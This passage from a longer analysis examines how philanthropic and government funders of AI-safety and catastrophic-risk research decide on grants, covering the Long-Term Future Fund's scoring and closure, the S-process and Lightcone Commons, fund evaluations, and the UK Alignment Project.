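The fund did not try to even out its spending from year to year. If donations rose, it would look for more applicants and lower the threshold, and if they fell, it would raise the threshold or refer people elsewhere. A proposal with a mean score of 2.7 failed in August 2023, although the fund had accepted proposals just above 2.0 a year earlier. If the scores were comparable, saving some of the earlier money would have paid for better projects. The managers replied that they were not experts on when to spend, that donors could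 invest spare money better than the fund could, and that donors had complained about funds holding unspent money. These are fair reasons for a small fund to leave the timing to its donors, but the policy meant that a rejection could reflect the month of the application as much as the project's relevance to catastrophic risk.

### What the managers weighed

Zhang described a typical borderline case from 2023. A student or recent graduate of a leading university wants a stipend for independent research, perhaps on a project that a well-known mentor likes but the fund's managers find uninspiring. The applicant has some relevant experience and is clearly interested in the subject, but nothing stands out. Zhang thought the median such application would score slightly below 2.5 and just above 2.0. Signs of exceptional talent or dedication would raise the score, and evidence of deceit or reckless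 behaviour would lower it.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary*, published in November 2024, gives nine more fictionalised cases that narrowly passed or failed. The requests range from $6,000, for weekend work on replacing parts of a language model with readable programs, to $175,000, for three years of doctoral research on predicting how AI systems behave. One applicant wants $105,000 to develop security standards for companies that make DNA to order, and has already advised such companies, some of which adopted the recommendations. Another needs $25,000 to finish a book on the law of catastrophic AI risk. The descriptions give about as much space to the applicant's achievements as to the project. They do not include the outcomes, as one reader complained, so applicants can see which factors counted but cannot tell how much weight each one had.

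Sometimes confidence in a researcher outweighed doubts about the research. Oliver Habryka, a fund manager who also runs the online forum LessWrong, recommended $220,000 for a year of Alexander Turner's work on AI alignment, although he had long disagreed with Turner's research directions. He considered the fund's grants to Turner probably among its best in recent years. The work had produced more insight than he expected, and he thought it more important to reward someone who proved him partly wrong than someone whose results he could predict. He also supported a $100,000 grant to Vanessa Kosoy for mathematical research, although he had barely studied its central theory and nobody had managed to explain it to him simply. He relied on references and on the understanding she had shown in other discussions.

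Funding people in this way guards against a manager's own errors about which subjects matter. It also uses the researcher's quality as a proxy for the relevance of the research. That is safer when the manager can point to something specific that surprised them, as Habryka could with Turner, than when the judgement rests mainly on reputation.

Zhang's first large recommendation was a $200,000 grant for the three founders of Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events. Zhang considered the team strong enough to justify the grant, but had not yet judged whether such markets would help. More than a year later, the team was performing at least as well as expected, but Zhang had become less sure of the grant's value.

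Other grants depended on counterfactual impact. Parikh supported $72,827 for an AI safety workshop in Japan run by Conjecture, a British AI company, but estimated that the grant was only about a quarter as cost-effective as it first appeared. He worried about giving the company more influence. He also noted that an organisation with flexible funds can get a grant for its most attractive project and spend the money it saves on something less useful.

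None of this shows that a grant with a mean score of +4 achieved more than one with +2.6. In 2023, a reader asked how many people who had received money for training were doing useful work several years later. The fund had no public figures, although it was planning retrospective studies with outsiders.

### Screening for harm

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which some of the same managers run, uses the same scale from −5 to +5, with a likely threshold of 2.5 to 3, but adds an explicit check for harm. The fund's *Our grantmaking process* contrasts grants with investments in start-ups. An investor usually loses no more than the money invested, while a bad grant can leave the world worse off. The managers therefore try to screen out any project with a sufficiently high probability of causing large harm, but they give no figure for this threshold.

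They worry most about work that speeds up AI progress, because it leaves less time to develop protective measures. They also worry about "safety-washing", in which a dangerous system gains an undeserved reputation for safety and people become complacent. Both dangers are hard to spot in a proposal, since research that makes AI systems easier to control may also make them more useful and so speed up their development.

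Averaging scores can let a harmful project through when only one fund manager has noticed the danger. Scores of +5, +5 and −1 have a mean of 3.0, so the project would pass a threshold of 2.9 even if the third manager were right that it would do harm. A screen for harm can stop such a project however highly the other managers score it.

Zhang gives anonymous examples of how this worked at the Long-Term Future Fund in *Select examples of adverse selection* (2023). One application was full of fashionable terms and had several endorsements, but the managers could not tell the proposed work from ordinary research on making AI more capable. The fund rejected other applications because of credible evidence of plagiarism, invented data or harm to colleagues. The main reason for rejection overall was that the expected results did not justify the cost, and the most common reason among Zhang's examples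 was mediocre work under an earlier grant.

Zhang also described a case in which too much caution could have prevented a good project. While Zhang was still looking into some minor concerns about the applicant, another funder paid for the project, apparently without the same checks. Zhang later found that almost certainly none of the concerns had come true.

How strict the screen should be depends on how the harms compare with the successes. A commenter from Manifund, another small funder, described two imaginary portfolios of 100 projects each. In the first, one project is worth +1,000 units, four are worth −100 each and the rest achieve nothing, so funding everything yields 600 units. In the second, two projects are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, so funding everything loses 1,000. A screen that stopped half the good projects and half the harmful ones would, on average,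 cut the first portfolio's gain to 300 and the second's loss to 500. The commenter believed that reality was closer to the first portfolio. Nobody has measured the balance of harms and successes for research on catastrophic risk, and a single grant that seriously accelerated a dangerous technology could make the harms outweigh the successes.

Screening also works badly if funders do not share what they find. Zhang reports that several donors had supported projects because they assumed the Long-Term Future Fund would approve them, but it had already rejected some of them. The fund rarely published its reasons, partly to protect applicants and partly because others might treat its subjective judgement as fact. Sharing reasons would help donors avoid harmful projects, but it would also spread one manager's mistake to other funders.

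### Closure and a full-time successor

The managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing the fund. Parikh, its head by then, gives his reasons in the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. When the fund began in 2017, few others made grants for AI safety, but several funders now do so on a large scale. He and his colleagues also had other work they thought more valuable. Legal difficulties contributed too. The grants he was most excited about were often to individuals, companies or projects close to politics, and these took a disproportionate amount of time and created risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism. He limited what he would consider to suit the Centre.

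The managers assigned about $2.8 million of the remaining money to existing applicants and similar projects, much of it through a new platform called Lightcone Commons. About $0.9 million more went to starting a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Parikh did not want the new team to inherit the old name, because he thinks the fund's record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people. If he is right, the scale and threshold mattered little to how good or bad the fund was, and other managers could use the same procedure and choose very different grants.

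The successor has a narrower scope. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, it mainly supports research, policy work and training that reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It also considers subjects such as whether AI systems can be sentient. It supports biosecurity and nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI. Its grants are usually between $10,000 and $150,000. A narrow scope lets a small team know its subject better, but a biologist with an idea for detecting pandemics can no longer apply.

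Parikh doubts that "evaluator hours" are the largest obstacle to spending billions of dollars well, whereas Coefficient Giving's AI staff have complained of a shortage of grantmakers. He would rather improve the field's ability to notice and act on important ideas that others underrate. He argues that full-time grantmakers seldom develop this ability because they spend little time building organisations or doing technical work. His fund therefore relied largely on people who spent most of the week on such work and assessed grants in their remaining time.

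EA Funds has taken the opposite approach, appointing Lowe Lundin as full-time head and recruiting a full-time colleague. It attributes the recent success of its Animal Welfare Fund mainly to a leader who went full-time and hired a strong team. Full-time staff should also answer applicants faster, which matters because people who wait too long may take a safe job instead. EA Funds thinks new organisations are the field's scarcest resource, and hopes that quick, reliable early funding will persuade more people to found them.

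These views conflict less than they seem to. Parikh accepts that small grants benefit from dedicated staff, and his own fund's delays support that. The fund's website promised a decision within eight weeks, but in September 2023 a manager estimated the average wait at about two months, with a median of about one. More staff hours would probably have shortened the longest waits. The growth of an animal welfare fund is weak evidence about whether they would also have led to better choices. Lundin's team has promised quarterly reports with figures on its response times, so people will be able to check the claim about speed long before they can judge the quality of the grants.

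### Evaluating the funds themselves

Donors who give through a fund need a way to judge its managers. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities, investigates funds and charity evaluators to decide whether to rely on them. Its researchers request documents, identify the questions most likely to change their decision, and show those questions to the fund for comment. They then investigate until they can justify a decision. In 2023 they spent about 10 researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence.

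Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) recommended the Long-Term Future Fund. The evaluation found good applicants, a sound basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room for more funding. It also found that the managers recorded too little of their reasoning and answered too slowly, and blamed both problems mainly on a rise in applications that the staff could not keep up with. Missing reasons are a serious weakness in a system of scores, because a later reader cannot tell from a score of 2.6 alone whether the managers doubted the subject, the method or the applicant.

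The researchers found no justifiable reason to prefer this fund to a similar one run by Longview Philanthropy, or the reverse, so they split the money in their own Risks and Resilience Fund equally between the two. *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) explains the limits of such a comparison. Experts on catastrophic risk often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm, and most projects are too new to have a record. For some of Longview's grants, the researchers saw only the case it had presented to donors, which generally left out some of what it had considered internally. They saw only one project that Longview had considered thoroughly and then not funded. Giving What We Can had also helped start the Longview fund, a conflict of interest that it disclosed and tried to reduce.

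The researchers' standard for recommending a fund was that none of the available options they had evaluated was clearly better. Because this standard is relative, a fund can meet it without anyone knowing how much it reduces the risk of a catastrophe. An early version asked whether a fund reliably supported the most cost-effective opportunities, which was a stronger test than the researchers intended, and outside reviewers objected that nobody could claim to meet it.

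The 2023 verdict did not carry over to the Transformative AI Fund. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* notes that the new fund has different managers and a different scope, and that the fund had no record of grants to examine. The researchers counted it as a good sign that the old managers had handed over roughly $1 million that they could have given out as grants. That is reasonable but modest evidence, since Parikh also advises the new fund.

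By then Longview was closing its fund too, leaving Giving What We Can without either fund it had relied on. Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements in 2026. Its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that only one, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, was available and ready for evaluation. The plan does not give individual reasons for the other seven. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027, when it should have made enough grants to assess.

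Until then, part of the money donors give to the Risks and Resilience Fund from October 2026 will be held back, or all of it if the nuclear fund does not pass. Giving What We Can prefers waiting to making a quicker, less informed choice. The delay is worthwhile only if the evaluations have a good chance of changing where the money goes. One reason to doubt this is that in 2023 the researchers could not tell which of the two funds they compared was better. If no fund passes in 2027, the researchers expect to choose projects themselves with advice from experts.

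## The S-process: giving each recommender a share of the money

The S-process lets each recommender direct a share of the money, so one enthusiast can be enough to secure a grant. The Long-Term Future Fund instead averaged its managers' scores, so a project that one manager loved and two thought useless would usually fail. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the S-process, and the S stands for simulation.

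The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises the reviewing and publishes recommendations. Donors make the grants and decide whether to follow the recommendations. The main donor is Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, whose largest interest is the risk from advanced AI.

### From curves to grants

In *Zvi’s Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the 2021 round, in which he and five other recommenders directed $9.6 million. Tallinn chose them from a list of candidates, partly at random, aiming for varied perspectives and a mix of new and returning people. They looked through the applications, declared conflicts of interest, investigated the applicants that interested them and argued about them in several long meetings. The software showed where they disagreed, which helped them decide what to discuss. Their answers became final at the end of the third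 meeting.

A recommender gives those answers by drawing a curve for each applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do once the applicant has received a given amount. The curve can fall as the amount grows but never rise. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how useful it would be to let each of them direct another dollar.

The recommenders then take turns allocating money (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). On each turn in the 2021 version, the software assigned $1,000 of a recommender's share to the applicant ranked highest by that recommender's curves, given what everyone had already assigned. The turns continued until the money ran out.

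Suppose a funder lets Ana, Ben and Cleo each direct $100,000. One applicant wants to develop an unusual theory about controlling AI, and another wants to monitor sewage for new viruses. Each curve falls in a straight line from the value of the first dollar to zero.

| | Theory: value of first dollar | Theory: worth nothing after | Monitoring: value of first dollar | Monitoring: worth nothing after |
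| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 9 | $300,000 | 8 | $800,000 |
| Ben | 0 | – | 8 | $800,000 |
| Cleo | 0 | – | 8 | $800,000 |

Ana's money goes to the theory project, while Ben's and Cleo's goes to monitoring. As Ana funds theory, the value she places on its next dollar falls. The value she places on the next dollar for monitoring also falls, because Ben and Cleo are funding it. On her curves, the next dollar for theory is worth more than the next dollar for monitoring until the money runs out, when both are worth 6. The theory project gets $100,000 even though two of the three recommenders think it worthless.

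It would have received nothing under averaging, because the average value of its first dollar is only 3, while another dollar for monitoring would still be worth 5 after monitoring had received the entire $300,000.

A zero in the final table can mislead. Ana thinks well of monitoring, but she gave it nothing because Ben and Cleo had already paid for the part she valued most. If they had given it nothing, she would have divided her $100,000 equally between the two projects.

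This method doesn't require recommenders to agree on a unit of value, because the algorithm compares Ana's 9 only with her own 8 and never with Ben's numbers. That is useful because Mowshowitz thought honest estimates of impact would differ between applicants by factors of ten or more, but nobody entered numbers that far apart. In practice, their values worked mainly as rankings.

The shape of a curve still matters, and it can reward applicants for asking for more. In 2021, recommenders set the value of the first dollar, the amount after which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent. The default was a straight line. Suppose two applicants have equally valuable first dollars, but one could use $1 million and the other $100,000. If the money runs out when another dollar is worth half as much as the first, they get $500,000 and $50,000. The smaller group could have got the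 full $100,000 it needs by persuading recommenders that it could use $200,000. Recommenders could bend the curve to correct for this, but Mowshowitz thought they corrected far too little.

Some recommenders also draw curves that do not express their views. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, Zach (2026) describes his first round as a recommender, in 2026. One experienced colleague's curves initially implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. When Zach objected, the colleague raised the limit for some applicants. A recommender who thought he might be that colleague replied that the figure had made more sense in context. Either way, this seemingly technical setting could have cost a large organisation hundreds of thousands of dollars.

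### The 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists grants worth $34.33 million, more than the expected $10–20 million. Tallinn was the only funder. Six of the twelve recommenders sat on the Main Track and three on each of two specialised tracks. Recommenders on the Freedom Track looked for ways to prevent AI from concentrating power, and those on the Fairness Track looked for ways to use AI to help people with little power. Recommenders could fund applications outside their own track.

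The two small tracks had the same number of recommenders and the same expected budget of $2–4 million each. Recommenders on the Freedom Track ended up directing $13.99 million, and those on the Fairness Track $1.8 million. Per person, that is about $4.7 million on the Freedom Track and $0.6 million on the Fairness Track, compared with $2.5 million on the Main Track. The gap presumably reflects how far Tallinn chose to defer to each recommender.

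The track names are a poor guide to where the money went. Applications marked for the Freedom Track received $11.8 million from all recommenders combined, less than the track's own recommenders directed. At least $2.2 million of the track's money therefore went to applications that were not marked for it.

The round also had a thirteenth, simulated participant, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose curves were the average of everyone's, weighted so that each person had equal influence. It directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total, which gave some money to applicants with broad support.

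| Applicant | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Synthetic Mean | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| SecureBio | $754,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $754,000 |
| Ovelle Bio | $559,000 | $0 | $0 | $108,000 | $667,000 |
| METR | $192,000 | $265,000 | $15,000 | $76,000 | $548,000 |

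MIRI, which works on the danger of advanced AI, got 97% of its recommendation from three people. FAR AI, an AI safety research group, got about three-quarters of its recommendation from the Synthetic Mean. This may be because MIRI had a few strong champions, while many people thought fairly well of FAR AI but few put it first. However, the table records who paid, which depends only partly on who approved. The Fairness Track's zero for MIRI could mean that its recommenders disliked MIRI, that they had other priorities for a small budget, or that the Freedom Track had already met the need.

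S-process results can also mislead when read without those of other funding rounds. In late 2023, another programme, Lightspeed Grants, was assessing many of the same applicants, and Tallinn was its largest funder too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund set its own amounts after Lightspeed's to avoid paying twice. ALTER, an Israeli research group, received $339,900 through Lightspeed and nothing through the S-process, so a donor who saw only the S-process result might wrongly conclude that the recommenders had rejected it.

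The recommendation for Ovelle Bio shows how little an objection counts. At least two recommenders publicly disowned it, but it still stood at $667,000. A majority vote might also have approved it, since ten of the twelve recommenders may have had no complaint, but a panel that gave each member a veto would have rejected it.

About $9.7 million of the $34.33 million consisted of matching pledges, which Tallinn would pay only as other donors gave. MIRI had already received $215,000 and needed to raise $1,392,000 elsewhere to collect the rest. FAR AI had chosen a rate of 25 cents for each outside dollar, so it had to raise about $2.9 million to collect its $719,000. The algorithm gave a boost to applicants who accepted such pledges, on the theory that Tallinn's money would bring in money from other donors. If those donors would have given anyway, the boost overstated the grant's counterfactual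 impact.

Because the curves continue beyond the money available, other donors can also use them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) sets out grants beyond what Tallinn was paying for. This is more useful to a donor than a list of winners because it shows where an extra dollar could go.

The 2026 programme was larger, with an estimated $20–40 million to distribute. The Survival and Flourishing Fund kept the three tracks and added separate rounds, each with its own recommenders, for climate change, animal welfare and technologies that enhance human abilities.

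### Speculation grants

A full round takes six to eight months, too long for a project that is about to run out of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund therefore also gives about 40 people, called speculators, budgets for making quick grants on their own judgement. Their combined budget was about $20 million in early 2025, up from $4 million when the program began, according to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*. A grant can come as little as a week after the request.

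Recommenders in the next S-process round then assess each grant, and their assessment changes the speculator's budget. In the fund's example, Alice has $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for an institute, leaving her with $150,000. The next round's recommenders judge that the $50,000 did as much good as $33,000 would have if every dollar had done as much good as the round's best dollar. Tallinn has set aside enough to credit speculators with three times that amount, so Alice gets $99,000 and her budget rises to $249,000. If he had credited her with only the $33,000, she would have had $183,000, less than she started with.

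These adjustments provide feedback within months, which is rare in work on catastrophic risk. But it reflects other people's opinions, formed before anyone knows what the project achieved. A speculator can do well by guessing what the next recommenders will like, even if the speculator and the recommenders are all wrong about the project's relevance. Speculators may also back projects they expect the recommenders to undervalue, but will usually have less to spend afterwards.

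The quick grant also serves as a filter. It guarantees an application a place in the next round, and although a recommender can add other applications, more than 95% of those assessed in past rounds had received a quick grant. An unusual project therefore usually needs two supporters, a speculator and then a recommender. If the amount recommended in the round is less than the speculator has already given, the applicant keeps the larger sum. For example, the Center for AI Safety had already received $433,911 when $289,000 was recommended in the 2025 round.

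### Lightcone Commons

In 2026, Habryka launched a new version of the S-process open to any donor giving away at least $100,000 a year. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected funders to give $15–25 million in the first round. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, planned to give about $5 million. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund planned about $2 million each. Habryka planned the first recommendations for around 23 October 2026 and a new round every three months.

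Funders can rank projects themselves, defer to recommenders (whom the platform calls evaluators), or do both. When several funders want to support the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one funder has a budget of $10 million and wants a project to receive up to $100,000, while another has a budget of $5 million and wants it to receive up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

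| | Funder with $10 million | Funder with $5 million | Project receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First $100,000 | $66,667 | $33,333 | $100,000 |
| Next $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $66,667 | $83,333 | $150,000 |

The rule makes it easy to recalculate everyone's share when a funder joins, leaves or changes a budget. It also gives funders a reason to hide their enthusiasm. If the first funder pretended not to care about the project, the second would pay the full $150,000, and the first could spend $66,667 on something else. Mowshowitz noticed the same temptation among recommenders in 2021, when it often mattered who paid for a project that several people liked, but he thought his colleagues had resisted it. On the new platform, funders can see one another's choices and must all approve the final allocation, so anyone who tries this too openly risks a response from the others.

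Recommenders earn 2% of the money they direct, and the platform charges 3%. A $100,000 grant costs the funder $105,000, though large donors pay lower fees. Habryka expects recommenders to need at least 40–50 hours to start and 20–30 hours in each round, so paying them should attract people who could not otherwise spare the time. But someone who directs $2 million earns $40,000, while someone who advises a donor to wait earns nothing on the money held back. Recommenders earn the fee by winning a funder's trust, which good judgement should help with but does not guarantee.

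Nobody on the platform can veto another funder's grant. Habryka can refuse to process a grant through his own organisations, but the funder can still pay it directly. He argues that people who strongly disagree about what is good can still share the cost of whatever they all support.

Several other changes address complaints about the older fund. Applicants don't need a speculation grant first, and matching pledges get no automatic boost. Recommenders can keep to subjects they know and skip the meetings, although funders may then trust them less. Staff read each application first and give it one to five stars, which saves time but could let their first impressions influence how the money is divided.

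### Variety within one donor's choices

The S-process funds a variety of work. In 2025, it supported DNA security, AI journalism, forecasting, whistleblowers and a life-extension charity, a list few committees would have agreed on. It also leaves less power with a permanent staff. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* contrasts it with giving money to a foundation and deferring to it on the details. The donor in an S-process can withdraw support from a recommender who argues badly without having to rebuild an institution.

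That donor also chooses the recommenders, so the group is only as varied as the donor wants. If none of them understands a field, the algorithm has no strong support for it to act on. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says results vary with who reviews, so it encourages rejected applicants to try again. Some recommenders return often. Mowshowitz, Nell Watson and Irene Solaiman took part in both the 2025 round and the one covered by the Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

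The 2021 round shows that a mixed group can still favour one community. Mowshowitz does not consider himself part of effective altruism, the movement behind many organisations in this field. He estimated that most of the money went to applicants with that movement's name or branding in their titles. The other recommenders mostly thought in its terms, and he felt he had failed to convey many of his concerns to them. Zach, another participant, thought several of the 2026 recommenders were predictably poor choices. That is one person's opinion, but a funder can test it by comparing how past recommenders' choices turned out.

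At present, the fund generally does not track what grantees do after a grant, although whoever pays the money may ask for a report. It also gives no feedback to unsuccessful applicants. Without regular checks like those Coefficient Giving's staff make, Tallinn can judge recommenders by their arguments but has little evidence about which of them picked useful research.

In Lightcone Commons, the donor has less control over who the recommenders are, because any funder can bring one. Habryka personally selects the others. His first list included himself, Mowshowitz, the fund manager Caleb Parikh, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, so a new donor who wants different views may have to find a recommender who holds them.

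### How much investigation stands behind a grant

Mowshowitz praised his colleagues but thought they had too little time. Usually only one person investigated an applicant, for a few hours at most, and many applicants got no investigation. Recommenders relied on what they already believed about an organisation or on what earlier funders had decided. He thought some grants of hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars were made after remarkably little investigation.

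The recommenders' workload grew with the number of applications they received, which rose from about 120 in 2025 to about 200 in 2026. The fund had told them to expect 30 hours of work. According to Zach, one task was to glance at 150–200 applications in an hour and rate their interest in each, which allows about 20 seconds per application. They then had to assess at least 50. Spending all of the remaining 29 hours on those, with no meetings, would have allowed about 35 minutes for each. Zach doubted that he had read any application in full, and recommenders often used AI summaries.

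The fund's staff replied that recommenders had divided the applications among themselves for deeper investigation, and had needed to form opinions on only 50. They confirmed that the software had damaged four of Zach's notes, which they could restore. Another recommender from the same round endorsed his criticisms. Zach still guessed that the grants would probably achieve more than half as much as a better system could with the same budget, and he thought the fund did much more good than harm. His opinion is useful because he was a harsh critic, but he gave it before Tallinn had decided what to fund that year.

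Limited time matters most when a judgement depends on a technical point. In 2021, a dispute about the yearly probability of nuclear war substantially reduced the prospects of ALLFED, an applicant that studies how to feed people after a global disaster. A critic objected that ALLFED had averaged several estimates without allowing for the years that had passed without a nuclear war. Suppose half the estimates are 1% a year and half are 5%. The average is 3%, but twenty years without a war make the higher estimate less credible and reduce the average to about 2.2%.

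ALLFED replied in the comments on Mowshowitz's post that the study it relied on had already taken the absence of accidental launches into account, so adjusting for it again would count the same evidence twice. Mowshowitz had meanwhile calculated for himself that the work would do plenty of good with or without the adjustment. ALLFED still received a large grant, but the episode suggests that a lot of money can depend on how a few busy people judge a specialised argument.

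### One person's mistake

A system that lets one enthusiast fund a project can fund harmful projects as well as excellent ones. Philosophers call this danger the unilateralist's curse. If any member of a group can act alone, the group will tend to do whatever its most optimistic member believes in.

Suppose twelve recommenders judge independently, and an excellent but unusual project has a 20% chance of exciting each of them. It has a 93% chance of exciting at least one, but less than a 1% chance of exciting a majority. A harmful project with a 10% chance of fooling each recommender has a 72% chance of fooling at least one and almost no chance of fooling a majority. Real recommenders share ideas and talk to one another, so the 93% and 72% figures would be lower in practice. The S-process is a good choice if missing an excellent project is worse than funding a harmful one. That is plausible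 for a small theoretical study, but much less plausible for work that could speed up a dangerous technology.

Ben gives the theory project zero whether he thinks it is useless or thinks it could cause a disaster, so the algorithm treats both judgements the same. Mowshowitz proposed letting recommenders enter negative numbers that everyone could see. The others could then decide whether to lower their own curves, so one recommender's warning could influence them without blocking the grant.

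In 2021, the fund's rules still let any recommender keep a grant off the public list, but not block the grant itself. The recommenders unanimously gave up this power. Mowshowitz explained that if he could have hidden a grant and did not, people would take his silence for approval. By 2025 the fund was instead marking disputed grants with asterisks, which warn readers but do not change the funding.

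Discussion did more, and in 2021 several organisations lost their support after other recommenders argued that they would do harm. But persuasion only works if the critic has time to make the case and the project's supporter is willing to listen. Lightcone Commons depends on persuasion even more, since its recommenders don't have to talk to one another. A funder who worries about large harms could require a second opinion on the riskiest projects and let one recommender's support be enough for the others.

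### Conflicts of interest in a small field

People who know enough to judge this research often work for or with the applicants. Recommenders in the S-process declare possible conflicts of interest and then vote on whether the person concerned must stand aside. A recommender who stands aside may answer questions about the applicant, but may not otherwise join the discussion or direct money to that applicant.

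In 2021, the group made Mowshowitz stand aside from two applicants. One was Lightcone Infrastructure, run by Habryka, another of that year's recommenders. Mowshowitz was unsure this was necessary and believed it had cost Lightcone a decent amount of money. Because the S-process depends on enthusiasts, excluding one can matter a great deal to the applicant, though sometimes it hardly matters because another recommender funds the applicant instead.

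The speculation grants have a similar rule. If a speculator is also a recommender, the software removes that person's own values before it works out how good their earlier grants were. Five of the nine recommenders named in 2025 also appear on the fund's list of speculators: Soares, Mowshowitz, Solaiman, Watson and Bálint Gyevnár.

These rules stop the most direct form of self-dealing. They do less to limit the influence of friendship or shared loyalties, and the people who vote on a conflict may have similar ties. The rules also would not prevent two recommenders from standing aside from decisions about their own organisations and funding each other's. Nobody has shown that this happened, and Mowshowitz found his colleagues cooperative and honest.

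Outsiders can check very little of this. Three of the twelve recommenders in 2025 chose to remain anonymous, and the fund's announcement does not list which recommenders were excluded from which grants. Soares, MIRI's president, was on the Main Track, which gave MIRI only $46,000. His colleagues may have excluded him from that decision, the other recommenders may have thought little of MIRI, or the Freedom Track may have already met MIRI's need. Publishing exclusions beside each grant would take almost no effort and would show whether he was excluded.

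In his announcement of Lightcone Commons, Habryka describes no rule for when recommenders should recuse themselves. He relies more on openness, and by default funders can see who each recommender is and how they rank the applicants. A funder who knows the field can use this to discount a recommender's praise for a friend's project. The wealthy newcomers the platform is meant to attract are less likely to know about these friendships.

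## Government programmes: the UK Alignment Project and US merit review

Public funders usually have to announce in advance who can apply, what reviewers will look for and who makes the decision, whereas a private donor can rely on a few people's judgement and publish little about it. The UK's Alignment Project asks for research on one danger, AI systems that act against human intentions. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) takes proposals from almost every science and judges them all by the same two criteria.

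### A call about one risk

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with about £15 million. AISI leads a coalition of governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. By February 2026, when AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first awards, new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

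AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets the scope with two questions. How can people prevent AI systems from endangering collective security, even if the systems try to? And how can people design systems that do not try? It then lists more specific questions for each discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. Some areas are much more detailed than others, but AISI says this mostly reflects where its staff and collaborators have worked so far rather than the areas' importance. Applicants can propose work not on the list if it addresses either main question.

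Universities, non-profits and companies anywhere in the world could apply for grants, usually of £50,000 to £1 million. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation, which ruled out most PhD students, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). AISI would try to pair independent researchers with an organisation that could receive the money. The Long-Term Future Fund paid many independent researchers directly, which is quicker but leaves no institution responsible for the grant.

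### Five criteria and no weights

Applicants began with an expression of interest. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 500 words for the problem and the proposed solution, 500 for deliverables and timing, and 200 for the budget. Reviewers then applied the five criteria in AISI's *How to apply*: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and whether the team and its resources were likely to deliver.

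A proposal had to pass all five criteria, so high relevance could not make up for an unworkable plan. AISI published no weights or pass marks. When an applicant asked which criteria mattered most for the shortlist, AISI answered that it judged proposals "holistically". It also said it had no preference between immediate and long-term benefits. Individual funders in the coalition could add their own criteria, which AISI has not published.

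The relevance criterion mainly tests whether a proposal fits the programme. The research must match the project's objectives, and the applicant should explain how it would advance a priority area, fill a gap in knowledge or help policymakers and practitioners. The actionability criterion covers how people would use the results. Neither criterion measures how much the research might reduce the risk, so two proposals could both pass even if one would reduce it far more than the other. Reviewers may well have considered this, but the published criteria did not require them to.

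The criteria also barely cover counterfactual impact. According to AISI's *Grants*, another AISI programme, the Challenge Fund, asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". The Alignment Project only asked applicants to explain why they needed its money, as part of the 200 words on the budget. None of the five criteria covered whether a project might do harm by speeding up AI development, which is the main thing the AI Risk Mitigation Fund screens for.

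### How 800 applications became 60 grants

AISI's Research Sponsors, experts assigned to particular proposals, assessed the expressions of interest. They then spent about three or four weeks helping the shortlisted applicants improve their plans. AISI excluded the sponsors from the final assessment so that they could not favour proposals they had helped to write. An independent panel reviewed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions.

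AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

| Stage | Proposals entering | Proposals passing | Share passing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expression of interest | About 800 | 101 | 13% |
| Full application | 101 | 60 | 59% |
| Both stages | About 800 | 60 | 7.5% |

About 700 of the 740 rejections therefore came at the first stage, based on about 1,200 words. The independent panel is the programme's best protection against favouritism, but it could affect only the last 41. An unusual idea that the Research Sponsors did not appreciate would never have reached the panel.

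The timetable allowed only a week between the deadline and the shortlist. Reviewers could have started earlier, since applications had been open for six weeks, but the schedule left little time for second opinions. Rejected applicants got no individual feedback, but they could revise their proposals and reapply in a later round. AISI said in February 2026 that this round would open that summer, but it did not. In *The Alignment Project*, AISI now says, without giving a reason, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

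The successful projects came from fields as different as economics and cognitive science. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could shape the behaviour of AI systems.

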